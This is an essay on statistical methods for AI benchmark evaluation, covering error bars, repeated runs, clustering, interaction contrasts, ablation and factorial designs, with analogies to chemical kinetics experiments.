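$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\text{Var}(p_i) + \frac{\text{average of } p_i(1-p_i)}{K}\right)$$

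Running each task more times shrinks only the second term, while adding tasks shrinks both. Miller calculates this for a benchmark whose tasks have success probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, which makes the variance between tasks 1/12 and the variance between runs 1/6. The table applies those values to benchmarks of two sizes.

| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Standard error (points) |
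|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 3.5 |
| 200 | 4 | 800 | 2.5 |
| 200 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 2.0 |
| 800 | 1 | 800 | 1.8 |

Running 800 tasks once gives a more precise score than running 200 tasks forever.

Repeats can help less than this on real benchmarks. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems, so there was little variation between runs to average out. Even unlimited repeats would narrow the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% at most. Repeats could help more elsewhere, because the study used a low temperature of 0.3 and a benchmark with few problems of middling difficulty.

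Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, concludes that averaging over repeated runs can greatly increase precision. This doesn't contradict the result from Zhou and colleagues, because they calculated the precision of a single score and Wang looked at paired differences. Pairing removes most of the variation in difficulty between tasks, so most of the remaining variation comes from the runs. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that with one answer per problem and no pairing, a typical pair of models must differ by 11 points for a significant result. Pairing alone or averaging alone lowers this to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

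A sweep is a paired comparison, so repeated runs of each task are useful. But they can't replace additional tasks, because the input may improve performance on some tasks more than others, and rerunning the same tasks doesn't reduce that variation.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce run noise, because it changes the behaviour under test and can turn variation between runs into variation between tasks, which repeated runs can't remove. In the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, one coding agent solved 31.4% of the tasks at a temperature of 1 but only 20.4% at zero.

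Whether the error bar should include variation between tasks depends on the question. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* separates accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Only run noise matters for accuracy on the exact questions. Terminal-Bench's published intervals include only run noise, which Wang calls incorrect. They fairly describe uncertainty about those particular tasks, but they are too narrow for a claim about command-line work in general, which is what most readers want to know about.

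### Related questions

The formulas so far assume the tasks are independent. Many benchmarks break this assumption because they include several questions about one passage, or one question translated into several languages. A model that misreads the passage may get all of its questions wrong, so ten questions about it provide less information than one question on each of ten passages.

A clustered standard error allows for this. It adds up the products of the deviations from the average for every pair of questions within a group, and increases the error if they tend to go the same way. For groups of equal size $m$, the standard error grows by a factor of about

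$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between results in the same group. Suppose the 200 tasks in the example came from 50 codebases with four tasks each, and the differences within a codebase had a correlation of 0.3. The paired standard error would rise from 2.9 to 4.1 points, and the interval would only just exclude zero.

The correction can be much larger. Miller found that for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the simple one. On RACE-H, another reading test, which has only three or four questions per passage, the clustered standard error was 10% larger.

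Repeated runs of one task are a cluster too. Zhou and colleagues show that if an evaluator treats 99 problems with five runs each as 495 independent results, the interval is about half as wide as it should be for a claim about new problems and about twice as wide as it should be for a claim about those 99. The remedy is to average the runs of each task and then calculate the standard error across tasks. Paraphrases need the same care, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) keeps all versions of a question together when it resamples the data to estimate uncertainty.

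### How many tasks, and how many comparisons

Miller gives a formula for the number of tasks needed to detect a true effect of size $\delta$. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding the effect, it is

$$n = \frac{7.85\,(\omega^2 + \sigma_L^2/K + \sigma_H^2/K)}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\omega^2$ is the variance of the true effect from task to task, and $\sigma_L^2$ and $\sigma_H^2$ are the run variances at the low and high levels. In the example above, where each task had one run per level, the bracketed term is about 0.17, so 200 tasks are roughly enough to detect an effect of 8 percentage points. Detecting an effect of 3 points would take about 1,560 tasks if 18% of them still changed result between levels.

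In an example, Miller calculates that a 3-point difference requires 969 questions and concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. The calculation contains an arithmetic error. The assumed correlation of 0.5 gives $\omega^2 = 1/12$, not 1/9, so the answer should be about 727. But the example also omits run noise. With Miller's run variance of 1/6, the formula gives about 3,600 questions with one run per question and about 1,000 with ten.

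For agents, *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation that, on 500 software tasks, detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs per task and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36. Halving the effect quadruples the number of runs needed, which suggests that the calculation accounts only for noise between runs and applies only to those 500 tasks.

A sweep with five levels has ten pairs of levels to compare, and each comparison adds a chance of a false alarm. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four models of equal ability. Testing all six pairs at the 5% level produced at least one false difference in 19% of the simulations. In real results from six models, 5 of the 15 pairs looked different, but only 3 still did after correcting for the number of tests.

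Mandujano Reyes recommends first testing whether there is any difference, then comparing pairs with a correction for multiple tests. The levels in a sweep have an order, so the evaluator can often avoid needing this correction by making the slope of the whole curve the main result, which requires only one test.

### Current guidance on error bars

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small, so the correct ones would be 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

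Official guidance now calls for uncertainty estimates but leaves most of the statistics to the evaluator. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in 2026. It tells evaluators to report standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals (the Bayesian equivalent). It also recommends running several trials per item and calculating how many items are needed, and it calls it best practice to settle the research plan before collecting data (preregistration). The guide is mainly for question-and-answer tests, although many of the practices also suit agents.

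NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* opened a draft US guide for comment until March 31, 2026. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for the calculations, which handles paired and clustered results and corrects for multiple comparisons.

### A slope in place of a partial order

In a rate law, a tenfold increase in $[A]$ multiplies the rate by $10^m$, whatever the starting rate. A score can't behave like this because it stops at 100%. The odds of success can. If $p$ is the chance of success, the odds are $p/(1-p)$, which has no upper limit, and their natural logarithm is the log-odds. Logistic regression, which *Analyzing LLM Evaluations* recommends for pass-or-fail data, fits a straight line to the log-odds:

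$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + \beta\log_{10}x$$

Here $x$ is the level of the input, and $\beta$ is the slope per tenfold increase. In the example, the odds are 110/90, or 1.22, with 3 worked examples and 126/74, or 1.70, with 30. The log-odds rise from 0.20 to 0.53, so $\beta$ is 0.33, with a paired standard error of 0.12. Since $0.33/\ln 10 = 0.14$, the odds are proportional to $x^{0.14}$, and this exponent is the closest equivalent to a partial order in an evaluation.

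The slope $\beta$ supports much weaker conclusions than a reaction order does. Chemists have a theory of how molecules react that explains why an order should hold over a range of concentrations. No law requires a model's log-odds to rise linearly with any input, so $\beta$ describes only the levels in the sweep. The evaluator should check that the line fits at three or more levels, and report the scores themselves if it doesn't.

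The slope also averages over unlike tasks, which can distort it badly. In the next invented benchmark, every task has a slope of 1, but half the tasks are hard and half are easy.

| Tasks | Score at the low level | Score at ten times that level | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard half | 4.7% | 11.9% | 1.0 |
| Easy half | 88.1% | 95.3% | 1.0 |
| All | 46.4% | 53.6% | 0.29 |

The average score's slope is less than a third of that of any single task in the benchmark. Benchmarks like the one Zhou and colleagues used, where a model is almost certain to pass or fail most problems, are the most prone to this.

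Pairing can avoid this problem. Suppose that raising the input multiplies the odds of solving a task by $r$. Then the chance that the model solves the task only at the high level is $r$ times the chance that it does so only at the low level, however hard the task is. If $r$ is the same for all tasks, we can estimate it from the tasks whose result changed. In the example with 200 tasks, the estimate is 26/10, or 2.6, which gives a slope of $\ln 2.6 = 0.96$ with a standard error of 0.37. This slope is nearly three times the slope of 0.33 for the average score.

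Both numbers are correct. The lower one describes how the benchmark score responds to the input, and the higher one describes how a single task responds, assuming all tasks respond alike. NIST's statistical models of question difficulty do something similar for larger experiments, but they require more assumptions about the data.

### Floors and ceilings

An input can't raise the score much if the model already solves nearly every task (a ceiling effect), and may not visibly raise it if the model solves almost none (a floor effect). A flat line at either end is therefore weak evidence that the input doesn't matter. If a model solves none of 200 tasks at any level of the input, its true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, and could have increased severalfold without producing a success.

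Flooding is especially likely to push scores near the ceiling, which can hide the effect it is meant to isolate. Suppose the evaluator in the example repeats the sweep with a much larger token budget and better tools, and the score with 3 worked examples rises from 55% to 97%. If $\beta$ is still 0.33, going from 3 to 30 examples will raise the score only to 97.8%. The effect shrinks from 8 points to 0.8, or fewer than two tasks out of 200, and the evaluator will probably report that worked examples make no difference.

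If a flooded reaction is too fast to time with a stopwatch, a chemist can use a faster instrument. An evaluator whose scores are near 100% can't solve the problem by converting them to log-odds, because the conversion adds no data to a difference of two successes, and the log-odds are infinite at exactly 100%.

The best remedy is to use harder tasks, which give the model room to improve without reducing the generous budget. The evaluator can find these tasks with a pilot, but should then discard the pilot runs. If the evaluator keeps only the tasks that the model failed at the low level and uses those same runs as the baseline, the baseline is zero by construction, and every lucky success at a higher level looks like an effect.

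A finer measure can also help, such as partial credit or the number of tokens the model needed to solve each task. The easiest fix is to lower the budget until the score falls to the middle of the range, but the sweep then measures the effect of worked examples when tokens are scarce. That effect may be different, and whether two effects count as different can depend on whether they are measured in points or log-odds.

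### A design fixed in advance

Zhu and Wang give an example of a fully specified design in *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (October 2026). They plan to measure how accuracy and cost depend on the language of a question and the language in which the model is told to reason. The paper is a protocol and contains no results on what models can do.

For Swahili, each model will be tested on each problem in four conditions: question and reasoning both in Swahili, both in English, and the two mixtures. The all-Swahili condition and the one with an English question and Swahili reasoning differ only in the language of the question. Seven languages with three conditions each, plus the shared all-English baseline, make 22 conditions. With 240 problems, three models and three token budgets, this comes to 47,520 runs.

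A program generates each problem in a language-independent form, so the correct answer is the same in every version. Two qualified reviewers will check each template. The runs will be in random order. Timeouts and garbled answers will count as failures, and nobody may repeat a run to get a better result. The main analysis compares conditions problem by problem, and one correction covers all five main tests. A supporting logistic model gives each token budget its own term, so it doesn't assume that log-odds rise linearly with the budget.

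Zhu and Wang provisionally set 2 percentage points as the smallest difference in accuracy worth detecting, and 240 problems are probably too few to detect it. In their trial calculation, which used placeholder assumptions, the main experiment first reached the target 90% chance of detecting its planned effects at 2,352 problems, or about 466,000 runs. They will choose the final number of problems after a pilot.

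One of the five tests checks whether the effect of the reasoning language differs between the smallest and largest token budgets. A sweep of languages at a single budget could not show this, however many problems it included.

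## Checking whether the effect depends on what was held fixed

A one-factor sweep measures the effect of one input at one setting of everything else. An evaluator who reports this as the general effect may be wrong, because a held input may interact with the one under study and change its effect at another setting. A generous supply of a held input may also change how the system works, so that the sweep measures a process that wouldn't occur under ordinary conditions.

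Interactions are common in reactions that need a catalyst. Wang (2024), in *Visual Methods for the Analysis of Reaction Kinetics*, gives the example of a Heck reaction, which joins an aryl halide to an olefin. Early in the run, the rate is proportional to the concentration of the olefin and doesn't depend on that of the aryl halide. Later, when less aryl halide is left, the rate is proportional to the concentration of the aryl halide and doesn't depend on that of the olefin. A chemist who flooded this reaction with aryl halide would probably conclude that only the olefin matters, and one who flooded it with olefin would conclude the opposite, each correctly for the conditions they tested.

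Landi and Monaco (2024), in *IPLOT‐VKA*, define a partial order as the slope of log rate against log concentration at a particular point, so the order can vary from point to point. In simulated data for a reaction of water with an epoxide, they found best-fitting orders of 0.6 and 0.7. The mechanism behind the data has no fixed orders, so these values would probably change if the data covered a wider range.

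### An excess that changes the reaction

The permanganate experiments that Ostwald credited include a case where flooding works and one where it fails. Harcourt and Esson, in *On the Laws of Connexion between the Conditions of a Chemical Change* (1866), mixed permanganate with oxalic acid, sulphuric acid and manganous sulphate at 16°C. They stopped the reaction after a few minutes by adding potassium iodide and measured how much of the permanganate's oxidising power was left. They varied one substance at a time, counting the others in molecules per molecule of permanganate.

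Manganous sulphate speeds up the reaction, and the reaction also produces it, so its level rises during a run. In four minutes, 0.8% of the permanganate reacted with no manganous sulphate at the start, 9.7% with one molecule, 70.1% with two, 84.6% with three and only 85.8% with ten. Harcourt and Esson therefore used at least three molecules in their later experiments, so that the manganous sulphate produced by the reaction would make little difference.

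Oxalic acid behaved very differently. The table shows the percentage of permanganate that reacted in three minutes, with and without sulphuric acid.

| Oxalic acid (molecules) | No sulphuric acid | 15 molecules of sulphuric acid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.8% | 20.5% |
| 3 | 35.3% | 62.9% |
| 5 | 43.5% | 87.4% |
| 6 | 42.1% | 91.7% |
| 8 | 12.2% | 61.6% |
| 10 | 7.6% | 17.0% |
| 20 | 7.4% | 8.7% |
| 30 | 7.7% | 9.0% |

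Permanganate oxidises oxalic acid, so the early rise is no surprise. In Harcourt and Esson's explanation of the fall, permanganate and manganous sulphate first form manganese dioxide, which then oxidises the oxalic acid. When there is enough oxalic acid, the dioxide combines with it to form a compound that breaks down more slowly than free dioxide reacts. By their formula, the compound needs two molecules of oxalic acid for each molecule of dioxide, or ten for each molecule of permanganate. Without sulphuric acid, the reaction slowed almost to its minimum rate at about ten molecules, and the liquid stopped turning cloudy with undissolved dioxide at the same point. Sulphuric acid delays the formation of the compound, which would explain why the fall came later in the series that included it.

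This is a worse problem for flooding than an ordinary interaction, because the usual check for a plateau would miss it. With sulphuric acid present, the results at 15, 20 and 30 molecules of oxalic acid were 9.7%, 8.7% and 9.0%. A chemist who started with a large excess would find that adding more made hardly any difference, and might conclude that the oxalic acid could be ignored. But the reaction would be about a tenth as productive as with six molecules, and would follow a different route. The chemist would discover this only by running the reaction with much less oxalic acid or by looking at the liquid.

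Even on the plateau, where the total after four minutes stayed nearly the same, the liquid went from pink to brown faster as the amount of manganous sulphate increased.

Harcourt and Esson checked whether their excess was large enough to stay constant. They started one series with the amounts left at the end of another, so it had 99 parts of each acid instead of 100, and 11 parts of manganous sulphate instead of 10. The two series gave nearly identical results. This rules out depletion as a problem, but it can't show whether 100 parts is already enough to change the reaction.

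Their flooded runs also produced a misleading straight line. With three units of sulphuric acid, the permanganate's oxidising power followed the first-order law, as it should when only one substance is changing. With one unit or four, it didn't. They proposed that the oxalic acid was reducing two manganese oxides at once, the dioxide and a lower oxide that formed from it. If $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are the rates at which oxalic acid removes the dioxide and the lower oxide, and $\beta$ is the rate at which one turns into the other, the total left after time $t$ is the sum of two exponential terms:

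$$y = y_0\left[w\,e^{-\gamma t} + (1-w)\,e^{-(\alpha+\beta)t}\right], \qquad w = \frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta-\gamma}$$

Here $y_0$ is the total at the start. When $\alpha = \gamma$, $w$ is 1, so the second term disappears and the equation reduces to $y = y_0e^{-\gamma t}$, the first-order law. More sulphuric acid raised $\alpha$ faster than $\gamma$, so the two rates were equal at one level of acid and unequal on either side of it. A chemist who had worked only at that level would have seen a perfect first-order reaction and would have had no reason to suspect a second oxide. Harcourt and Esson decided the reaction was too complex for their purpose and moved on to a simpler one, between hydrogen peroxide and hydriodic acid.

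Many chemists now avoid the problem by not using a large excess. *Continuous addition kinetic elucidation* (Williams, Killeen and colleagues, 2023) describes reaction progress kinetic analysis, in which chemists run a reaction under realistic conditions and take frequent measurements. To check that the reaction works the same way from start to finish, they can begin a second run at the concentrations the first one reached partway through. If the two curves don't match from that point on, the product may be slowing the reaction, or the catalyst may be losing activity.

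Evaluators can apply this check to token budgets. They run the same tasks with caps of 2 million and 16 million tokens, then compare the percentage solved within the first 2 million tokens under each cap. If the cap only determines when the software stops the run, the two percentages should match apart from noise. If the agents with the larger cap have solved fewer tasks by then, they are working differently, perhaps because they can see the budget and pace themselves.

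The comparison can't detect changes that come later in a run. For example, a long run in McFadyen and colleagues' experiment depended on summaries of old text that a short run might never have needed. Evaluators have to read some long transcripts to see whether the agent lost anything important. Too much reasoning can also do harm, as the apple-and-orange test showed, mostly when the evaluator forces the model to use it.

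### The interaction contrast

To test for an interaction, the evaluator repeats the sweep at a second level of the held input. This takes four scores. Let $y_{00}$ be the score with both inputs low, $y_{10}$ the score with only the studied input raised, $y_{01}$ the score with only the held input raised, and $y_{11}$ the score with both raised. The interaction contrast is the difference between the two effects:

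$$IC = (y_{11} - y_{01}) - (y_{10} - y_{00})$$

If it is zero, the studied input has the same effect at both levels. The name comes from epidemiology. *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection* explains that researchers there use it to see whether two risk factors together add more to the risk of disease than the sum of their separate effects.

*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five scaffold components: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. Each component was a block of instructions in the prompt. The reflection block, for example, told the agent to ask itself after each observation whether it had learned anything useful. The table shows results on 100 HotpotQA questions, which require the agent to combine several facts. Scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how well the words of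 the answer match the correct one.

| Model | Tool use only | Tool use and reflection | Effect of reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.284 | 0.212 | −0.072 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.369 | 0.441 | +0.072 |

The input held fixed here is the model. Reflection has an effect of $-0.072$ with the 8B model and $0.072$ with the 70B model, so the contrast is $0.072 - (-0.072) = 0.144$. An evaluator who tested only the 8B model would recommend leaving reflection out, and one who tested only the 70B model would recommend including it.

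However, these scores come from a single random seed. Liu repeated some combinations on the 8B model with ten seeds, and the average score was 0.233 with tool use alone and 0.193 with reflection added ($p = 0.008$). Reflection still seems to hurt the smaller model, but by 0.040, little more than half the original estimate. Tool use alone had the highest score of all 32 combinations in the first run, so chance probably inflated that score.

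The 70B model has no such repeats. If we keep its single result, the contrast falls to 0.112. We estimate from the ten seeds that the effect of reflection varied by about 0.037 from seed to seed. If it varies as much on the 70B model, the contrast has a standard error of about 0.04 and a 95% interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.19. The interval excludes zero, but tool use with reflection tied for the best of the 32 combinations on the 70B model, so this score was probably lucky too.

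Eight of the other combinations include tool use but not reflection. Adding reflection to each raises the score by an average of 0.008 on the 8B model and 0.023 on the 70B model, a contrast of only 0.015. So the large contrast either applies only when the scaffold contains nothing but tool use, or comes mostly from chance.

An interaction is harder to measure than an effect because it combines the noise from two estimates. In the earlier invented example, going from 3 to 30 worked examples raised the score on 200 tasks by 8 points, with a standard error of 2.9. Suppose the evaluator repeats the sweep with a larger token budget and finds an effect of 2 points, with the same standard error. The difference between the effects is −6 points, and if their errors are independent, its standard error is $2.9\sqrt{2}$, or 4.1. The 95% interval runs from about −14 to 2. The evaluator can't rule out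 that the effect is the same at both budgets, or that it has vanished at the larger one. Reporting the interval is therefore better than reporting "no significant interaction".

The second level should be one that matters in practice. If the main sweep used a budget on the plateau, the repeat could use an ordinary customer's budget. For a categorical input such as the scaffold or the prompt, the evaluator can use another common choice. Liu tried three wordings of the component instructions, and tool use alone beat the full scaffold by 3% to 20% with all three. But the ranking of the six combinations tested changed a lot between wordings, with correlations of only 0.14 to 0.49.

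### Removing one component from a full scaffold

Developers often use ablation to measure what a part of a scaffold contributes, removing that part and leaving the rest in place. *The Little Scientist* (2026), for example, compares a full scaffold with versions that lack the agent's predictions, its record of causes, or its review of failed predictions. Ablation is the closest thing in agent research to flooding, because everything except the component under study is fully supplied. It has the same weakness, since the result may apply only when everything else is present.

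In Liu's experiment, the 8B model scored 0.24 on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, with all five components and 0.42 without planning. An ablation would therefore measure an 18-point drop from planning. A developer who removed planning because of this result would do well, since the best of the 32 combinations scored 0.43. But 18 points is much too high as an estimate of planning's general effect. Liu also calculated each component's Shapley value, which averages its effect over every possible order of adding the components. The value for planning was −0.057, so on average it lowered the score by about 6 points.

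Ablation can be more misleading when two components depend on each other. In this invented example, they either work only together or do the same job.

| Components present | Score if A and B work only together | Score if A and B do the same job |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40% | 40% |
| A only | 40% | 60% |
| B only | 40% | 60% |
| Both | 60% | 60% |

If A and B work only together, removing either one from the full scaffold lowers the score by 20 points. Adding the two ablation results gives 40 points, although A and B together add only 20. If they do the same job, removing either one doesn't change the score, and a developer might delete both as useless and lose 20 points.

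Adding components one at a time to a bare scaffold leads to the opposite mistakes. Two components that work only together appear to have no value, and the value of duplicates is counted twice. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) gives this as the reason for testing components in combination. A partial check needs only one more run, with all the components in question removed. If the combined loss differs from the sum of the separate losses, the components interact. *The Little Scientist* includes a run of this kind, with the whole reasoning layer deleted.

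The two approaches gave opposite results for every component on the 70B model. The table, calculated from Liu's HotpotQA scores, shows the effect of adding each component to tool use alone and to a scaffold that already has the other four.

| Component | Added to tool use alone | Added to the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection | +0.072 | −0.057 |
| Memory | +0.043 | −0.062 |
| Planning | +0.030 | −0.033 |
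| Structured reasoning | +0.022 | −0.011 |

Two unlucky runs could have produced much of the pattern in which each component seems to help a simple agent and get in the way of a complicated one. Every number in the middle column depends on the score for tool use alone (0.369), and every number in the last column on the score for the full scaffold (0.372). Both are among the three lowest scores of the 16 combinations with tool use, and each comes from one run of 100 questions. If tool use alone had scored 0.402, the average of the 16, planning and structured reasoning would no longer help when added to it. If the full scaffold had also scored 0.402, structured reasoning would help there.

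A full scaffold can also resemble the flask with too much oxalic acid. Its five blocks of instructions make the prompt longer, and the extra text might distract the model regardless of its content. Liu tested this by replacing components with meaningless padding of the same length. The padded prompts scored 0.031 and 0.024, compared with 0.198 and 0.177 for prompts with real components, and Liu concluded that the content matters, not the length. However, agents without tool use scored between 0 and 0.099, so the padding had probably also replaced the tool instructions. A better test would add padding to a prompt that keeps the tool instructions.

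### When separate effects are enough

Liu's experiment also contains evidence that interactions can be safely ignored. On the 8B model's HotpotQA scores, a formula that gives each component a fixed effect and adds them up explained 91.6% of the variance:

$$\text{score} = c + w_1s_1 + w_2s_2 + w_3s_3 + w_4s_4 + w_5s_5$$

Each $s$ is 1 if the component is present and 0 if not. Adding a term for each of the ten pairs of components raised the variance explained only to 93.7% and made predictions worse. When Liu left out each combination in turn and predicted it from the other 31, the formula without interactions explained 87.2% of the variance, and the formula with pairwise terms explained 74.8%. Liu concludes that developers can assess the components independently if the aim is to predict the score.

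Tool use accounts for most of this success. The 16 combinations with tool use averaged 0.204, and the 16 without it averaged 0.043. That difference explains 86% of the variance, and the other four components together add less than 6 percentage points. As Liu acknowledges, the instructions for tool use also contained the command for submitting an answer, so agents without them could be expected to do badly.

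A developer who has already decided to include tools wants to know how the other four components affect the score. Among the 16 combinations with tool use, the separate effects of those four components explain only about 37% of the variance. The rest could be interactions or noise, and noise could account for most of it, because the 16 scores have a standard deviation of 0.040, about the same as the variation in a single combination's score across seeds. With so much noise and only 32 scores, a formula with 16 adjustable numbers will predict badly even if some of the interactions are real. The comparison therefore shows that this experiment can't estimate the pairwise interactions reliably, but it doesn't show that there are none.

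The ten-seed results suggest that the interactions are smaller than they first appeared. In the first run, structured reasoning and reflection each lowered the score when added to tool use, but the two together lowered it much less than the sum of their separate effects. The interaction contrast was 0.126 in that run and 0.045 over ten seeds. In another of Liu's examples, structured reasoning lowered the score by 0.068 when added to tool use alone but raised it by 0.094 when planning and reflection were also present. The combination that produced that gain scored 0.254 in the first run but averaged 0.170 over ten seeds, so much of the gain was probably luck.

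Interactions may also matter less for stronger models. On Claude Haiku 4.5, tool use alone scored 0.396 and all five components together scored 0.398. But these prompts gave the agent only four steps per question, so the result is weak evidence about planning or memory in tasks that take hours.

### Interactions that depend on the scale

Whether an interaction exists can depend on how the evaluator measures the effect. In the next invented example, an input triples the odds of success at both levels of a held input.

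| Held input | Studied input low | Studied input high | Difference | Ratio of scores | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 25% | 15 points | 2.5 | 3 |
| High | 90% | 96.4% | 6.4 points | 1.07 | 3 |

At 10%, the odds are 1 to 9, and tripling them gives 3 to 9, or 25%. At 90%, the odds are 9 to 1, and tripling them gives 27 to 1, or 96.4%. The gain in log-odds is $\ln 3$, about 1.1, in both rows. The interaction contrast is −8.6 in points, which is substantial, but zero in log-odds. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* gives a formula for each scale. On the ratio scale, no interaction means $y_{11}y_{00} = y_{10}y_{01}$, and on the odds scale the same equation holds with odds in place of scores.

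An effect can also be the same across groups when measured as a difference but vary when measured as a ratio. In an example from *Methods in causal inference. Part 2*, a treatment raises an outcome from 5 to 10 in one group and from 15 to 20 in another. The difference is 5 in both groups, but the outcome doubles in the first and rises by a third in the second.

*Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* states a general rule. If both inputs affect the result, they must interact on the difference scale, the ratio scale or both. The reason is simple algebra. No interaction in differences means $y_{11} = y_{10} + y_{01} - y_{00}$. Substituting this into the condition for no interaction in ratios gives

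$$(y_{10} - y_{00})(y_{01} - y_{00}) = 0$$

which is true only if at least one of the inputs has no effect when the other is low. An evaluator who asks whether two useful inputs interact, without naming a scale, can therefore always find an interaction.

The permanganate measurements show the same thing. Going from five to eight molecules of oxalic acid lowered the percentage that reacted by 31.3 points without sulphuric acid and by 25.8 points with it. Sulphuric acid made little difference to the drop in points but a large difference to the relative drop, which was 72% without it and 30% with it.

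Large genetic studies have the same problem. In *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, Costantino, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) tested whether genetic effects on 32 traits differ between men and women, using data from UK Biobank, a British health study. They found 188 significant interactions on the usual scales. Of these, 23% disappeared when they took logarithms of the trait, and 46% under that or some other power transformation. Height was one of the clearest cases. A gene variant that makes everyone 1% taller adds more centimetres to men, who are taller on average, so on the usual scale it seems to have a larger effect in men.

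The right scale depends on the question. A company deciding whether to pay for a longer prompt wants to know how many more tasks the agent will solve, so it should use points. Someone asking whether an input works the same way for weak and strong models should probably use log-odds. Chemists use ratios because their rate law is a product. The evaluator should pick the scale before seeing the results and publish all four scores so readers can calculate the contrast on another scale.

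Some interactions don't depend on the scale used for the scores. Costantino and colleagues point out that if a factor raises the result in one setting and lowers it in another, no transformation that keeps the scores in the same order can remove the interaction. In Liu's first run, reflection had this kind of effect, lowering the 8B model's score and raising the 70B model's. The reversal might still disappear if the 70B model were run with more seeds.

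## Choosing between one-factor sweeps and factorial designs

A factorial design varies several inputs together, over all combinations of their levels or a chosen fraction of them. An evaluator runs the smallest possible one by testing an input at two levels, then repeating the test at a second level of an input that was held constant. With two levels per input, three inputs have 8 combinations, five have 32 and ten have 1,024. The usual alternative, which most statisticians advise against, is to choose a baseline and change one input at a time from there. This takes only 11 configurations for ten inputs.

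### The case for varying inputs together

The statistician R. A. Fisher developed the argument for factorial designs in the 1920s and 1930s, mainly for farm experiments. He pointed out that an experimenter who varies all the factors together can measure their interactions, and can measure each factor's effect as precisely as if the whole experiment had been about that factor. The conclusions also have "a wider inductive basis" because they come from many conditions instead of one. Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues (2026) trace the history of this argument in *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions*.

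Fisher's colleague Frank Yates defined the main effect of a factor as the average of its effects at each level of the others. For two factors, with the four scores named as in the interaction contrast above, the main effect of the first is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[(y_{11} - y_{01}) + (y_{10} - y_{00})\right]$$

Yates defined the interaction as half the difference between those two effects, or half the interaction contrast. Halving the difference gives the interaction the same standard error as a main effect.

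Varying one factor at a time can miss a large effect, as a textbook experiment on a chemical reactor shows. *Factorial 25*, an exercise from the University of São Paulo, lists the percentage of material that reacted under all 32 combinations of five factors. With every factor at its low level, 61% reacted, and raising only the amount of catalyst increased this to 63%. Over all 32 runs, however, the main effect of the catalyst is 19.5 points, because it adds an average of 6 points at the low temperature and 33 at the high one.

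### How many runs each design needs

Suppose each run has random error with variance $\sigma^2$. In a factorial experiment with $N$ runs, half the runs have a given input at its high level and half at its low level. The main effect is the difference between two averages of $N/2$ runs, so its variance is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N/2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{N/2} = \frac{4\sigma^2}{N}$$

and the same $N$ runs give this precision for every input. In a one-at-a-time experiment with $k$ inputs, there are $k+1$ configurations. If the experimenter runs each one $r$ times, an effect is the difference between two averages of $r$ runs, with variance $2\sigma^2/r$. The two variances are equal when $r = N/2$, so the total number of runs is

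$$\frac{(k+1)N}{2}$$

Three inputs take 16 runs one at a time and 8 in a factorial. Five inputs take 96 and 32.

This slightly overstates the difference, because every comparison uses the baseline and the experimenter can run it more often than the other configurations. The best split runs the baseline $\sqrt{k}$ times as often as each other configuration, which reduces the total to about 15 runs for three inputs and 84 for five.

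蔣's *One-Factor-at-a-Time Versus Designed Experiments* summarises examples from Veronica Czitrom's 1999 article of the same name. In one, engineers planned six runs to see how time and temperature affected electrical resistance, changing one factor at a time. A four-run factorial would have estimated both effects more precisely and also measured their interaction. In trials with people, a factorial design can require far fewer participants than separate trials. According to *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works*, a trial of seven parts of a therapy for depression required 632 participants. Seven separate trials of that size would require 4,424.

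For benchmarks, the formula accounts for noise between runs but not for how an input's effect varies from task to task. A factorial design estimates an input's average effect across configurations. With three inputs at two levels each, only two of the eight runs directly measure an input's effect at any one setting of the other two. A one-factor sweep is therefore the better choice for a product whose settings won't change.

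### How much of the space a sweep covers

Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, make a geometric argument against changing one input at a time. If we scale every input to run from −1 to 1, the possible settings form a cube, or its equivalent in more dimensions. An experimenter who starts at the centre and changes one input at a time never gets more than 1 unit away from it. Every run therefore lies inside the largest ball that fits in the cube, which fills this fraction of the volume:

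$$\frac{\pi^{k/2}}{2^k\,\Gamma(k/2+1)}$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The ball fills 79% of the square for two inputs, 52% of the cube for three and 0.25% of the hypercube for ten. Saltelli (2016) describes the ten-input case as leaving 99.75% of the possible combinations unexplored, and compares it to total blindness.

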